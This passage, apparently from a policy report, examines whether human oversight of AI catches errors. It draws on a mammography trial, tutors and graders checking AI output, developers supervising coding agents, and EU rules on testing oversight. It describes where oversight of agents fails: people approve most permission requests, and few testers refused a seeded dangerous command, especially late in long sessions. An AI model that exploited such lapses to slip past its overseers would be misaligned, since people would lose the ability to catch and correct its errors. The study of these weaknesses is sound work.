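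Even without a fall in interval cancers, the result is useful to a health service that is short of radiologists, because it shows that these Swedish centres could do much less reading with no evident loss of safety. The result applies to the whole arrangement: this software, these radiologists and a second reader for the riskiest cases. The trial did not test using the software to replace the second reader on every mammogram.

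### What each design can tell a regulator

| Design | Examples | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings with known wrong advice | Dratsch and colleagues; Taib and colleagues | How often overseers catch errors | Whether patients do better overall |
| Randomised trial of a workflow | MASAI | Outcomes for patients | Whether overseers catch the AI's errors |
| Follow-up of work without AI | Budzyń and colleagues; Pedersen and colleagues | Whether overseers stay competent | What caused a change, unless there is a good comparison group |

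Wrong advice makes up half the cases in some of these experiments, while a tool in use might be wrong far less often, so a poor result with wrong advice doesn't mean that a tool is unsafe. The knee study used an ordinary mix of right and wrong advice, which let researchers weigh the harm against the benefit. Researchers would need the system's real error rate to make the same comparison from an experiment that uses mostly wrong advice.

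Trials can measure what matters most to patients, but they are slow. MASAI recruited more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*) and published its final results more than three years later. It needed so many women because fewer than two in 1,000 developed an interval cancer. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of a program called Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). A regulator could not demand another trial of this size for every update, but a hospital could ask ten radiologists to read a few dozen difficult cases within weeks.

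MASAI's success also does not prove that its radiologists were good at catching the software's errors. The trial could have succeeded even if single readers had trusted every low score, as long as the software rarely gave a cancer a low score. If something later made the software less accurate, such as a new type of mammography machine, the hospital would depend on radiologists to notice cancers the software had scored as low-risk. The trial did not measure how often radiologists notice such cancers.

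## Overseers at work: an education task and software agents

A trial like MASAI can show how many cancers are missed, but not why a radiologist studies one scan closely and passes quickly over the next. To learn why, researchers have to watch overseers at work or ask them about it. Recent studies have done this with university tutors, exam graders and software developers. These studies describe how overseers spend their time, what they skip and why, but none measured how many errors people caught.

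### Eight tutors and a study assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed the eight tutors of a university statistics course in Germany for three months. The course's 159 students did weekly exercises with an AI chat assistant. The tutors, advanced students themselves, already taught weekly classes and graded exercises. They now also had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for bad behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on how it should have responded. The AI Act treats systems that grade students as high-risk, but probably not an assistant that only helps them practise.

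Tutors read the assistant's hints only after students had received them, so they could not stop a bad hint from reaching a student. The lecturer also wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before letting it affect students. For the first two months, the tutors' feedback did not change the assistant.

The tutors also saw only part of what the assistant did. It had 2,493 interactions with students during the course. If each was a separate conversation and the tutors read only the required minimum for 12 weeks, they read about a fifth of them.

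One researcher observed the tutors' weekly meetings without taking part. The team also ran workshops after six and 12 weeks and gave the tutors four questionnaires. It judged the work by five qualities that psychologists associate with good jobs: whether it is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people and makes tolerable demands. These qualities can affect whether oversight works, because a bored overseer who sees no point in the task is likely to lose the self-control and fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary.

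### Boredom, doubt and isolation

The tutors had few complaints about their autonomy or the amount of work. Their main complaint was repetitiveness, which all eight mentioned in the second workshop. They called the task "boring" and "like a chore", and one reached the point of not wanting to read any more. They mentioned the repetitiveness less often in their weekly meetings as the months passed.

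The tutors also doubted that their feedback made any difference, and for two months it made none. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Only one tutor's questionnaires showed a growing feeling of competence between weeks five and nine, although people usually feel more competent with practice. Some tutors felt less competent than before.

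The tutors found the task difficult partly because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation but taken the opposite view in another. As with unfair outputs, nobody could calculate the tutors' detection rate without first choosing a standard.

The tutors also missed contact with students. In the questionnaires, the gap between oversight and ordinary tutoring was widest for connection with other people, yet the tutors hardly raised this in the first workshop. They complained constantly about boredom, but the questionnaires showed no clear difference in how stimulating the two jobs were. An employer that used only a staff survey or only a meeting could therefore have missed one of these problems.

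### Twelve graders with 15 seconds per answer

To improve the tutors' interface, the researchers drew on workshops that some of them had held earlier. In those workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They told the graders that university rules required a human to oversee the system.

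Most graders began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon realised they could not finish this way, which made them feel that the AI was creating extra work. One said the layout of the answers had led them back into their old grading habits.

The graders then discussed checking only some of the answers. Several suggested checking unusual answers and those with zero or full marks, where they expected more mistakes. Others preferred answers from students who had narrowly failed, or those that were easiest or most fun to check. One grader who concentrated on full marks felt guilty about taking points away, while another felt better looking for points that the AI had wrongly withheld. Graders who followed these feelings would correct harsh marks more often than generous ones, and a single detection rate for both kinds of error would not show the difference.

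The graders also sketched the interfaces they wanted. All four groups included ways to sort or group answers, and one added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange ones with colleagues. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, so that nobody would feel obliged to regrade everything. Leaving it out makes sense if the university openly relies on spot checks. But if the university tells students that a person has considered every mark, it would be in the same position as the British employers whose managers only glanced at applicants rated red.

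### Six changes in week nine

The researchers updated the tutors' interface once, in week nine. They added five features and rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' feedback, mainly by asking for shorter explanations and hints that gave less away.

| Change | What it offered tutors | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | A choice of which conversations to read, for example by length | Tutors valued the choice and found the work less dull |
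| Peer sharing | A page for discussing conversations with other tutors | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Comments on the feedback they had written | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | A way to set a conversation aside | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | A way to correct a misunderstanding directly | More targeted help, but students could not reply |
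| New instructions for the assistant | Evidence that their feedback had an effect | Welcome, but it happened only once |

Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, and the eighth reported no change. On connection, tutors praised peer sharing, but all except one rated the task as only as sociable as before or less so. Faas and colleagues suggest that a small amount of contact made the tutors notice how little they had. Tutors may also have been kinder about the new features in a discussion than on a form.

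These results are tentative. The tutors had the new interface for only about three weeks, at the busiest time of the semester, and no comparison group kept the old one. All six changes took effect at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of a better screen from the effect of finally seeing the assistant change.

The popular conversation filter can also lead tutors to miss errors. They used it to find the most interesting conversations, but dull ones can contain wrong explanations too. To keep tutors motivated and still get a fair picture of the assistant, a course could let them choose some conversations and assign the rest at random.

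The tutors continued to doubt whether their work mattered, and a better interface could not have resolved those doubts. An interface can show tutors that they disagree, but the teaching staff have to decide how the assistant should behave. An interface also cannot show the effect of feedback that nobody uses. The lecturer had good reason to be cautious, because untested feedback could have made the assistant worse for 159 students. But the lecturer could have told tutors each week which suggestions the teaching staff planned to adopt and why they had rejected others.

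Some remedies would create new problems. With closer contact, tutors would see more of what individual students wrote in conversations that may have felt private. Several tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that an overseer who learns from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

### Developers and their agents

Software developers oversee coding agents, which are AI systems that plan a programming task and carry it out by reading files, editing code and running commands. Software development is not among the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, so the Act does not require anyone to oversee a coding agent as such. A hiring tool that a company builds with an agent's help can still be high-risk because of what the tool does.

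Coding agents take many steps between human checks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent Claude Code. In those sessions, each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

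Even a reliable agent can make mistakes over so many steps. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake is about 10% over ten actions (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% over 100. Someone who checks only the final result then has to find a mistake that may have been made partway through. An employer would have this problem if it let an agent search for candidates, contact them and draw up a shortlist, whereas a recruiter looking at a single score does not.

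For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they oversee software agents. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and 12 used agents every day.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things it must never delete and decided how much it could do without asking. Many then worked out a plan with the agent and split the job into small pieces that they could test separately. One learned to do this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and chose differently elsewhere.

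The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small and quick, so developers could wait and review the result. Some noticed trouble only because a run was taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, so one developer would stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the finished code, and they reviewed it more carefully when more was at stake. One developer who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

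The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so this division partly reflects their questions. Still, a regulator that looked only at the final approval would miss most of what these developers did to prevent errors.

### How developers decide what to check

Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so the developers relied on shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan closely and then assumed the agent had followed it. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between". This saves a lot of reading, but developers who do it will miss any departure from the plan that does not show in the result.

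Others relied on tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. Tests are quick and consistent, so they work better than skimming for many errors. But they detect only the problems that somebody thought to test for. Sometimes the agent had written the tests itself, so if it misunderstood the request, its code and its tests could share the same mistake. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests, which would shift the overseer's work from the code to the tests.

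Developers also skimmed summaries, lists of changed functions and diagrams of how data moved through the program, some made by the agent at their request. When they did not know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer released a feature written in the programming language Go, which they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", so a log would have recorded a complete review, but they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake, just as two police officers can accept the same wrong face match.

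Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. The developers described obstacles to doing more. They found it hard to know how much detail an agent needed, or when explaining a task took more effort than doing it. They were slower to understand code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

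### Approvals, interruptions and standing permissions

Usage records held by the companies that make coding agents can show how often people behave like this, which interviews cannot. Claude Code used to ask for permission before many of its actions by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. This fits the interview finding that developers put much of their effort into planning.

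Many users had also turned off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

As with VioGén's 95%, the approval rate alone does not show whether users were paying attention. Anthropic also ran a test with seeded errors, hiring 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. It replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

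Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 3% of them, as ordinary users do, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8, which is better than chance but far below the 2.85 of the discerning overseer in the earlier example. The decline during sessions looks like fatigue or habit, but testers who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the decline may partly reflect differences between testers.

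The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which has been the default for individual and team customers since August 2026. But the test measured what the 97% figure could not, and few of the organisations discussed so far have tried anything similar.

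Interruptions are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

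That may be true of some, but people don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which resembles how the developers noticed long runs. Others interrupted because they already had what they needed or had changed their minds. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early, so experience may not have caused the change.

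### From 17 developers to larger studies

Small studies like these can reveal a problem and suggest its cause, but they cannot show how common it is. They can also miss problems. If one overseer in ten has some difficulty, a random sample of eight people will include nobody with it 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a sample of 17 will miss it 17% of the time. These samples were also not random. The tutors all taught the same course, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the interviewers, where budgets for AI were generous.

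The interviews with developers may also be out of date, because those developers gave their agents fairly small tasks and users have since begun to delegate much larger ones. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. A developer with three agents working on day-long tasks may need to watch them more closely, but has less attention for each one.

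A regulator could use what the tutors, graders and developers reported to decide what to measure in larger studies:

- What share of outputs do overseers open, and are there more errors in the ones they choose than in a random sample of the rest?
- Do two overseers who see the same output agree on whether it is wrong?
- Do overseers catch more errors when they learn what happened to their earlier corrections?
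- How does the detection rate change over a shift, and after weeks in which nothing goes wrong?
- How often does a full review find a serious error in work that passed its tests or appeared to follow its plan?
- Do overseers miss more errors in subjects they do not know well, and can they tell when this is happening?
- When a system takes many steps, at which points can a person still prevent harm, and does anyone look at the work then?

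## Testing whether oversight works

Lawmakers have rarely asked for evidence that overseers catch mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American risk scores, including the Allegheny child-welfare tool. None required anyone to test how well people and a tool worked together before the tool came into use. Green sorted the documents by what they mainly require of the human.

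| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Guidance telling judges they need not follow the Public Safety Assessment | People often override algorithms for the worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

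Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged face matches to be right three times as often as they were. In several experiments, explaining how an algorithm works, a popular remedy, made people trust its wrong recommendations more. Overseeing an algorithm is also harder than the work staff did before. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

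Green's other objection is that oversight rules lend legitimacy to tools that agencies should not be using. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about a risk score called COMPAS but let judges consider it in sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it needs to be good enough to do so. The rules also shift blame to the people using the tools. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

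Green therefore wants agencies to justify a tool in a written report before they adopt it, and to show that the planned oversight works. Developers would first test the tool on members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would monitor how staff used the tool, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

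### What should follow a failed test

Walter (2023) and Green both want evidence that human oversight works. Green rejects abandoning oversight, although Walter counts Green among the researchers who would. Walter's *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief on the proposed AI Act, calls for compulsory tests for every high-risk use. The simplest tests would compare outcomes under human oversight with those the system would have produced alone.

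Walter and Green differ more over what to do when oversight fails. Walter wants the law to limit or even prohibit human oversight where it makes decisions worse. Green would let an algorithm decide mostly by itself only if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Otherwise, Green wants people to decide without the algorithm unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for randomised trials and likewise concludes that a system should not be used in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases.

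The right response to a failed test depends on why it failed. If a question has a clear right answer and overseers keep changing a good tool's correct answers to wrong ones, fewer overrides would mean fewer errors. If the tool is poor, removing the overseers would leave its errors in place. Where the overseer is also there to hear appeals, an error count can't justify removing the overseer.

Green's pessimism fits the bail judges better than the clinicians who read knee scans. Those clinicians caught two-thirds of the AI's errors and were more accurate than both the AI and themselves working unaided. But Green only asks regulators to presume that oversight fails until an agency shows that it works, and the knee study is the kind of evidence that could show this. The laboratory tests he proposes are a weaker part of his plan. The two hiring experiments described earlier gave such different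 results that a single laboratory study may be a poor guide to behaviour at work. A short experiment also can't reproduce the carelessness that people learn over months in which nothing goes wrong.

Testing can't resolve the objection about legitimacy. If a city's face-recognition system violates people's rights by tracking them wherever they go, an overseer who removes every false match makes the tracking more accurate. Whether to have the system at all is a political decision, so Green wants a vote as well as a test.

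### Checklists and experiments under Article 14

For the AI Act, Langer and colleagues describe a range of possible tests. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist. At the other, researchers watch overseers use the system for a set time and count how often they detect wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. For the supermarket chain's CV-ranking tool, the two approaches might look like this:

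| Ability in Article 14 | Checklist question | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | Has the recruiter had training on known weaknesses? | Can the recruiter predict which past applications the tool misjudged? |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has the recruiter had a warning? | Does the recruiter judge an application differently when a wrong score is visible? |
| Interpret the output | Does the screen explain the score? | Can the recruiter say what a given score does and does not measure? |
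| Override | Is there a button? | What share of known errors does the recruiter correct? |
| Interrupt | Is there a way to pause rejections? | How many wrong rejections go out before the recruiter stops a faulty run? |

A checklist can include harder questions than these. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes asking how the frequency of monitoring ensures that staff detect faults in time, and whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases. An employer would have to think about its answers, but it could still give good ones on paper without knowing how many errors its recruiters miss.

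Langer and colleagues expect the experiments that produce that number to require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, whom small companies rarely employ. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, and nobody has settled whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Some questions, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most, may take many studies to answer.

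Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear result. This would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, because an employer with excellent paperwork and inattentive recruiters would clearly pass the checklist and avoid the experiment. It would be safer to use the checklist only to rule arrangements out. If the override button does not work, for example, regulators do not need an experiment to show that oversight fails. They could then choose which of the remaining arrangements to test according to the harm at stake, and add a few at random so that no deployer can be sure of avoiding a test.

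### Defending an arrangement after the fact

Langer and colleagues warn that without a testable standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice in hindsight as the best one possible. This is because a company can interpret the usual evidence favourably whatever it shows. An employer can present a low override rate as a sign that the system is accurate, or a high one as a sign that its reviewers are vigilant. It can also attribute few complaints to satisfied applicants, or many to a working appeals process. Thames Valley Police could likewise defend Alvi Choudhury's arrest by citing its officers' visual check, because no rule specified how reliable such a check had to be.

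An employer can avoid this by committing in writing, before it sees any results, to what counts as an error, how it will find errors, what result would count as a failure and what it will change if oversight fails. Regulators could still disagree with the standard, but the employer could no longer pick one to fit the figures.

Testing oversight is harder when people disagree about what counts as a right answer. An employer can check whether a tool overlooked a forklift licence, but to test for fairness it has to say which definition of fairness it is using, and the result applies only to that definition.

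### What the logs can rule out

Suppose the supermarket chain now has 16 recruiters, each reviewing 500 applications a week with 36 seconds per application. The tool recommends whether to advance or reject each applicant. The chain counts a recommendation as wrong if it contradicts the job's written requirements. This standard misses subtler misjudgements, but it gives the test clear answers to check against. Before the test, the chain decides that oversight fails if the recruiters' final decisions contain more errors than the tool would make alone.

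Checking the logs is the cheapest first step, and it can put an upper limit on the detection rate. If recruiters open only 10% of the applications that the tool would reject, and cannot tell which of those rejections are wrong, they will catch about 10% of the wrong ones at best. The chain should fix this low review rate before paying for further tests. While the jobs are still open, it should also go back to the applicants nobody considered, since improving the process for next year's applicants won't help them.

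### Seeded errors and how many a test needs

If recruiters do open the applications, the chain needs to know how many wrong recommendations they catch. The standard formula for the number of known errors in such a test is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

Here *p* is the expected detection rate, *E* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a detection rate near 80% and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62.

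Finding 62 errors in ordinary work would take one employee nearly seven weeks. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, the chain would have to check about 3,100, which would take 258 hours at five minutes each. Checking only the recommendations that recruiters overrode would be faster, but it would miss the errors they accepted. With a detection rate of 80% and a false-override rate of 2.2%, recruiters would override 117 of the 3,100 recommendations, including 50 of the errors. The other 12 errors would be among the 2,983 recommendations they accepted.

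The formula also assumes that each error is an independent test, but a careless recruiter will tend to miss several. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors each recruiter sees and *r* measures how similar each recruiter's own results tend to be. If each recruiter sees six errors and *r* is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5.

| Margin of error | Known errors needed | Recommendations to check if 2% are wrong |
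|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 62 | 3,100 |
| 10 points, allowing for differences between recruiters | 93 | 4,650 |
| 5 points | 246 | 12,300 |

Seeding is much quicker. If the chain gives each recruiter one seeded error a week for six weeks, it gets 96 known errors, and at 36 seconds each, the recruiters spend less than an hour in total reviewing them. Someone also has to prepare the errors. Seeds make up only 0.2% of the applications, so recruiters have little reason to become unusually suspicious. In some of the experiments with radiologists, by contrast, around half the advice was wrong.

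*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science by planting errors, and the chain could use the same procedure with its recruiters. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known change. Here, two experienced recruiters would agree on the right recommendation for a fictional applicant, and the tester would reverse it. The procedure also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for errors. If recruiters catch 40% of planted errors in ordinary work but 80% when told that a batch contains mistakes, they have the skill but not the time or the habit of checking. If they catch 40% both times, they probably need better information or training.

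The detection rate will be misleading if the seeds are easier to spot than real errors. A fictional van driver without a driving licence, for example, is easier to spot than a real applicant who described relevant experience in unusual words. The chain should copy the kinds of mistake it has found in real applications, and include both wrong rejections and wrong recommendations to advance. If it wants a separate figure for each kind, it needs about 62 of each. Even then, the test won't show whether reviewers catch kinds of error that nobody has discovered. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper, proposes stress tests based on incentives, which the chain could try by seeding errors in a week when managers are pressing for quick shortlists.

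Using fictional applicants ensures that no real applicant receives a deliberately wrong recommendation, but the test can still affect real applicants. If a shortlist has 20 places and a fictional applicant takes one, the chain has to remove that applicant and give the place to the next real person before it sends any rejections. Seeding is riskier where an overseer's decision takes effect immediately. Police must not be able to act on a planted face match, and a planted scan result must never enter a real patient's record.

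The chain also has to count false overrides before deciding whether the oversight passes. At the rates above, recruiters would leave about 26 errors in every 1,000 recommendations instead of 20, which fails the chain's own standard.

### Second decisions without the tool

Seeding cannot show how much the tool influences ordinary decisions. To measure that, the chain could have two other recruiters judge 400 randomly chosen applications without seeing the tool's recommendation, the first recruiter's decision or each other's answers. Recruiters disagree even without AI, so the rate at which these two disagree with each other serves as a baseline. If they disagree with each other on about 15% of applications, but each disagrees with the original decision on about 25%, the extra ten points suggest that the tool is changing decisions, though they don't show whether it is improving them.

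A small panel could answer that by checking all 400 applications against the written requirements. The chain could then run Walter's comparison of the tool alone with the tool and recruiter together, and also measure how people do without the tool. The panel's work would also give a rough estimate of the tool's error rate. If the panel finds 8 wrong recommendations, the true rate is probably between 1% and 4%. The same recruiters would leave more errors than the tool alone if the rate is 1% and fewer if it is 4%, so the chain would need a larger sample before deciding anything.

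If the second recruiters get five minutes for each application instead of 36 seconds, the comparison will mix the effect of extra time with the effect of the tool. A panel drawn from the same company may also share its blind spots.

The main risk for applicants is that the panel discovers a mistake too late. The chain should therefore finish the second reading and correct any mistakes before it sends the rejections. More people will also see each CV, so the chain should remove names, addresses and anything else they don't need.

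### Watching recruiters and asking them why

Numbers from the earlier stages may show that recruiters miss errors on Friday afternoons, or miss one kind more than another, but not why. An observer could notice that the override button opens a slow form, or that recruiters sort the list by score and run out of time before reaching the bottom. Research offers little guidance here because, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note, most work on oversight is either theoretical or uses controlled and mostly artificial checking tasks.

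Interviews alone would be a poor measure of performance, because a recruiter who says "I always check the rejections" may sincerely believe it and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that did not show. Participants were often highly confident while missing the hidden defects. Some made only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

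It is more useful to show a recruiter a seeded error they missed and ask what they looked at. In a smaller preparatory study with 12 people, participants recognised only in retrospect that they had accepted outputs without checking them properly. People can also invent reasons afterwards, so the chain should compare their explanations with the log.

An observer will sometimes see that a real applicant is about to lose out because of a mistake. Speaking up immediately would make the recruiter's performance no longer typical, but the applicant would be harmed if the observer said nothing. A reasonable rule is to let the recruiter finish, record that they missed the mistake, and correct the decision before it takes effect.

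### Legal routes to the data

The AI Act does not require any deployer to run such a test, but its rules on logs, monitoring after sale and regulatory sandboxes could supply parts of one. The logs that deployers must keep would cover the six weeks of seeding. Providers could use their monitoring to combine results from several customers, since one supermarket chain may be too small to measure rare errors. A sandbox would let a provider test seeded errors before anyone's job application is at stake, but it cannot show how recruiters behave after a year with the tool.

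The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people, and about 43 million people in the EU work through such platforms, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive gives them a right to human review of significant decisions (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). It also requires platforms to review, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect the people who work through them.

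This recurring duty partly answers Langer and colleagues' question about how often to test. But a platform could review the effects on workers without testing its overseers. It could report how many couriers it suspended and how many won their appeals, yet not know how many wrongful suspensions its staff approved. To find out, it could have someone re-examine a random sample of suspensions, including those of couriers who never appealed. Two years is also a long time for software that changes every few weeks, so a platform should repeat at least the seeded-error test after each major update.

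Only four EU member states had adopted these rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had already passed their laws, and about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation at the start of the month, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Because a directive generally binds companies only through national law, platforms in most member states do not yet have to do the reviews. Even where the law is in place, the first review may not be due until late 2028.

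### Trade secrets, staff privacy and behaviour under observation

Providers may object that testing would expose their trade secrets. Green considers access to source code and training data necessary for judging whether an algorithm is trustworthy, but a test of oversight needs much less. The chain has to record what the tool recommended, what the recruiter did and what the right answer was, but not how the tool calculated the score. The provider's cooperation still matters because its software must accept fictional applicants and remove them later, so a buyer should secure that cooperation in the contract. A regulator could publish the method and the overall results but keep the seeds confidential, since recruiters who had read about them would recognise them.

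Recruiters have more to lose, because the logs that show whether anyone read an application also record how each employee spends every minute. A manager may be tempted to rank staff by detection rate, but with six seeded errors each, the ranking would be mostly noise. A recruiter who catches 80% of errors in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of catching four or fewer out of six, and a one-in-ten chance of three or fewer. Recruiters who feared discipline could also protect themselves by overriding anything doubtful, which would raise the false-override rate. The chain should agree the rules with staff representatives beforehand, report only pooled results, delete the names once it has combined the data, and rule out using the results in appraisals.

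People who know that someone is testing them may also work more carefully than usual. Keeping the whole test secret would avoid this, but staff who found out could reasonably feel deceived. The chain can instead tell recruiters that seeded errors will appear during the coming year, without saying when or which ones. It can then compare logs from before the announcement, after it and during the observer's visits. If recruiters spend 36 seconds on an application in ordinary weeks and a minute when an observer is in the room, the chain should take its detection rate from the ordinary weeks and use the visits only to learn how recruiters work.

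## Turning findings into guidance for providers and deployers

An employer that tests its recruiters will want to know whether the result is good enough, but no regulator has yet given a figure. Since 2025, three data protection authorities have published detailed advice on human oversight. They agree on most of what overseers need but do not say how long a review should take or how many errors an overseer should catch.

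### What the regulators advise

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes mistaken assumptions about oversight, such as that people who are allowed to overrule a system will feel free to do so. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, turns that paper's advice into about 40 measures. EU institutions can use it to find gaps in their oversight, but the EDPS did not design it as a test of legal compliance.

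The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened a consultation on its advice, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025. The advice consists largely of questions for organisations to ask themselves, such as whether overseers suffer for going against the algorithm. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates the final version to 23 July and describes its contents as requirements. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), presents them as practical help. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organisations had asked during the consultation whether the advice would be a set of requirements or practical help. The press release describes its legal status more accurately, but ignoring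 the advice would be risky because the same authority enforces Article 22 of the GDPR.

The British advice is still a draft. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) explains when human involvement is meaningful enough to stop a decision from being solely automated. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The finished guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice.

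Technical standards could fill some of the gaps. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the AI Act requirements which that standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for these standards, and the high-risk rules were postponed partly because the standards were late. An international project, ISO/IEC 42105, deals with guidance on human oversight, but following it would not by itself create the presumption. Until a harmonised standard covers oversight, providers have to work out for themselves what "effectively" means in Article 14.

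### Conflicts a deployer has to resolve

The ICO says a person must be meaningfully involved in every decision, so ad hoc spot checks are not enough. The EDPS accepts that people may have to review only a sample when there are too many decisions to check. A deployer can follow both if it uses samples only to check quality. An employer that reads 10% of rejections can estimate how often its tool rejects people wrongly, but the other 90% of rejected applicants have still had an automated decision.

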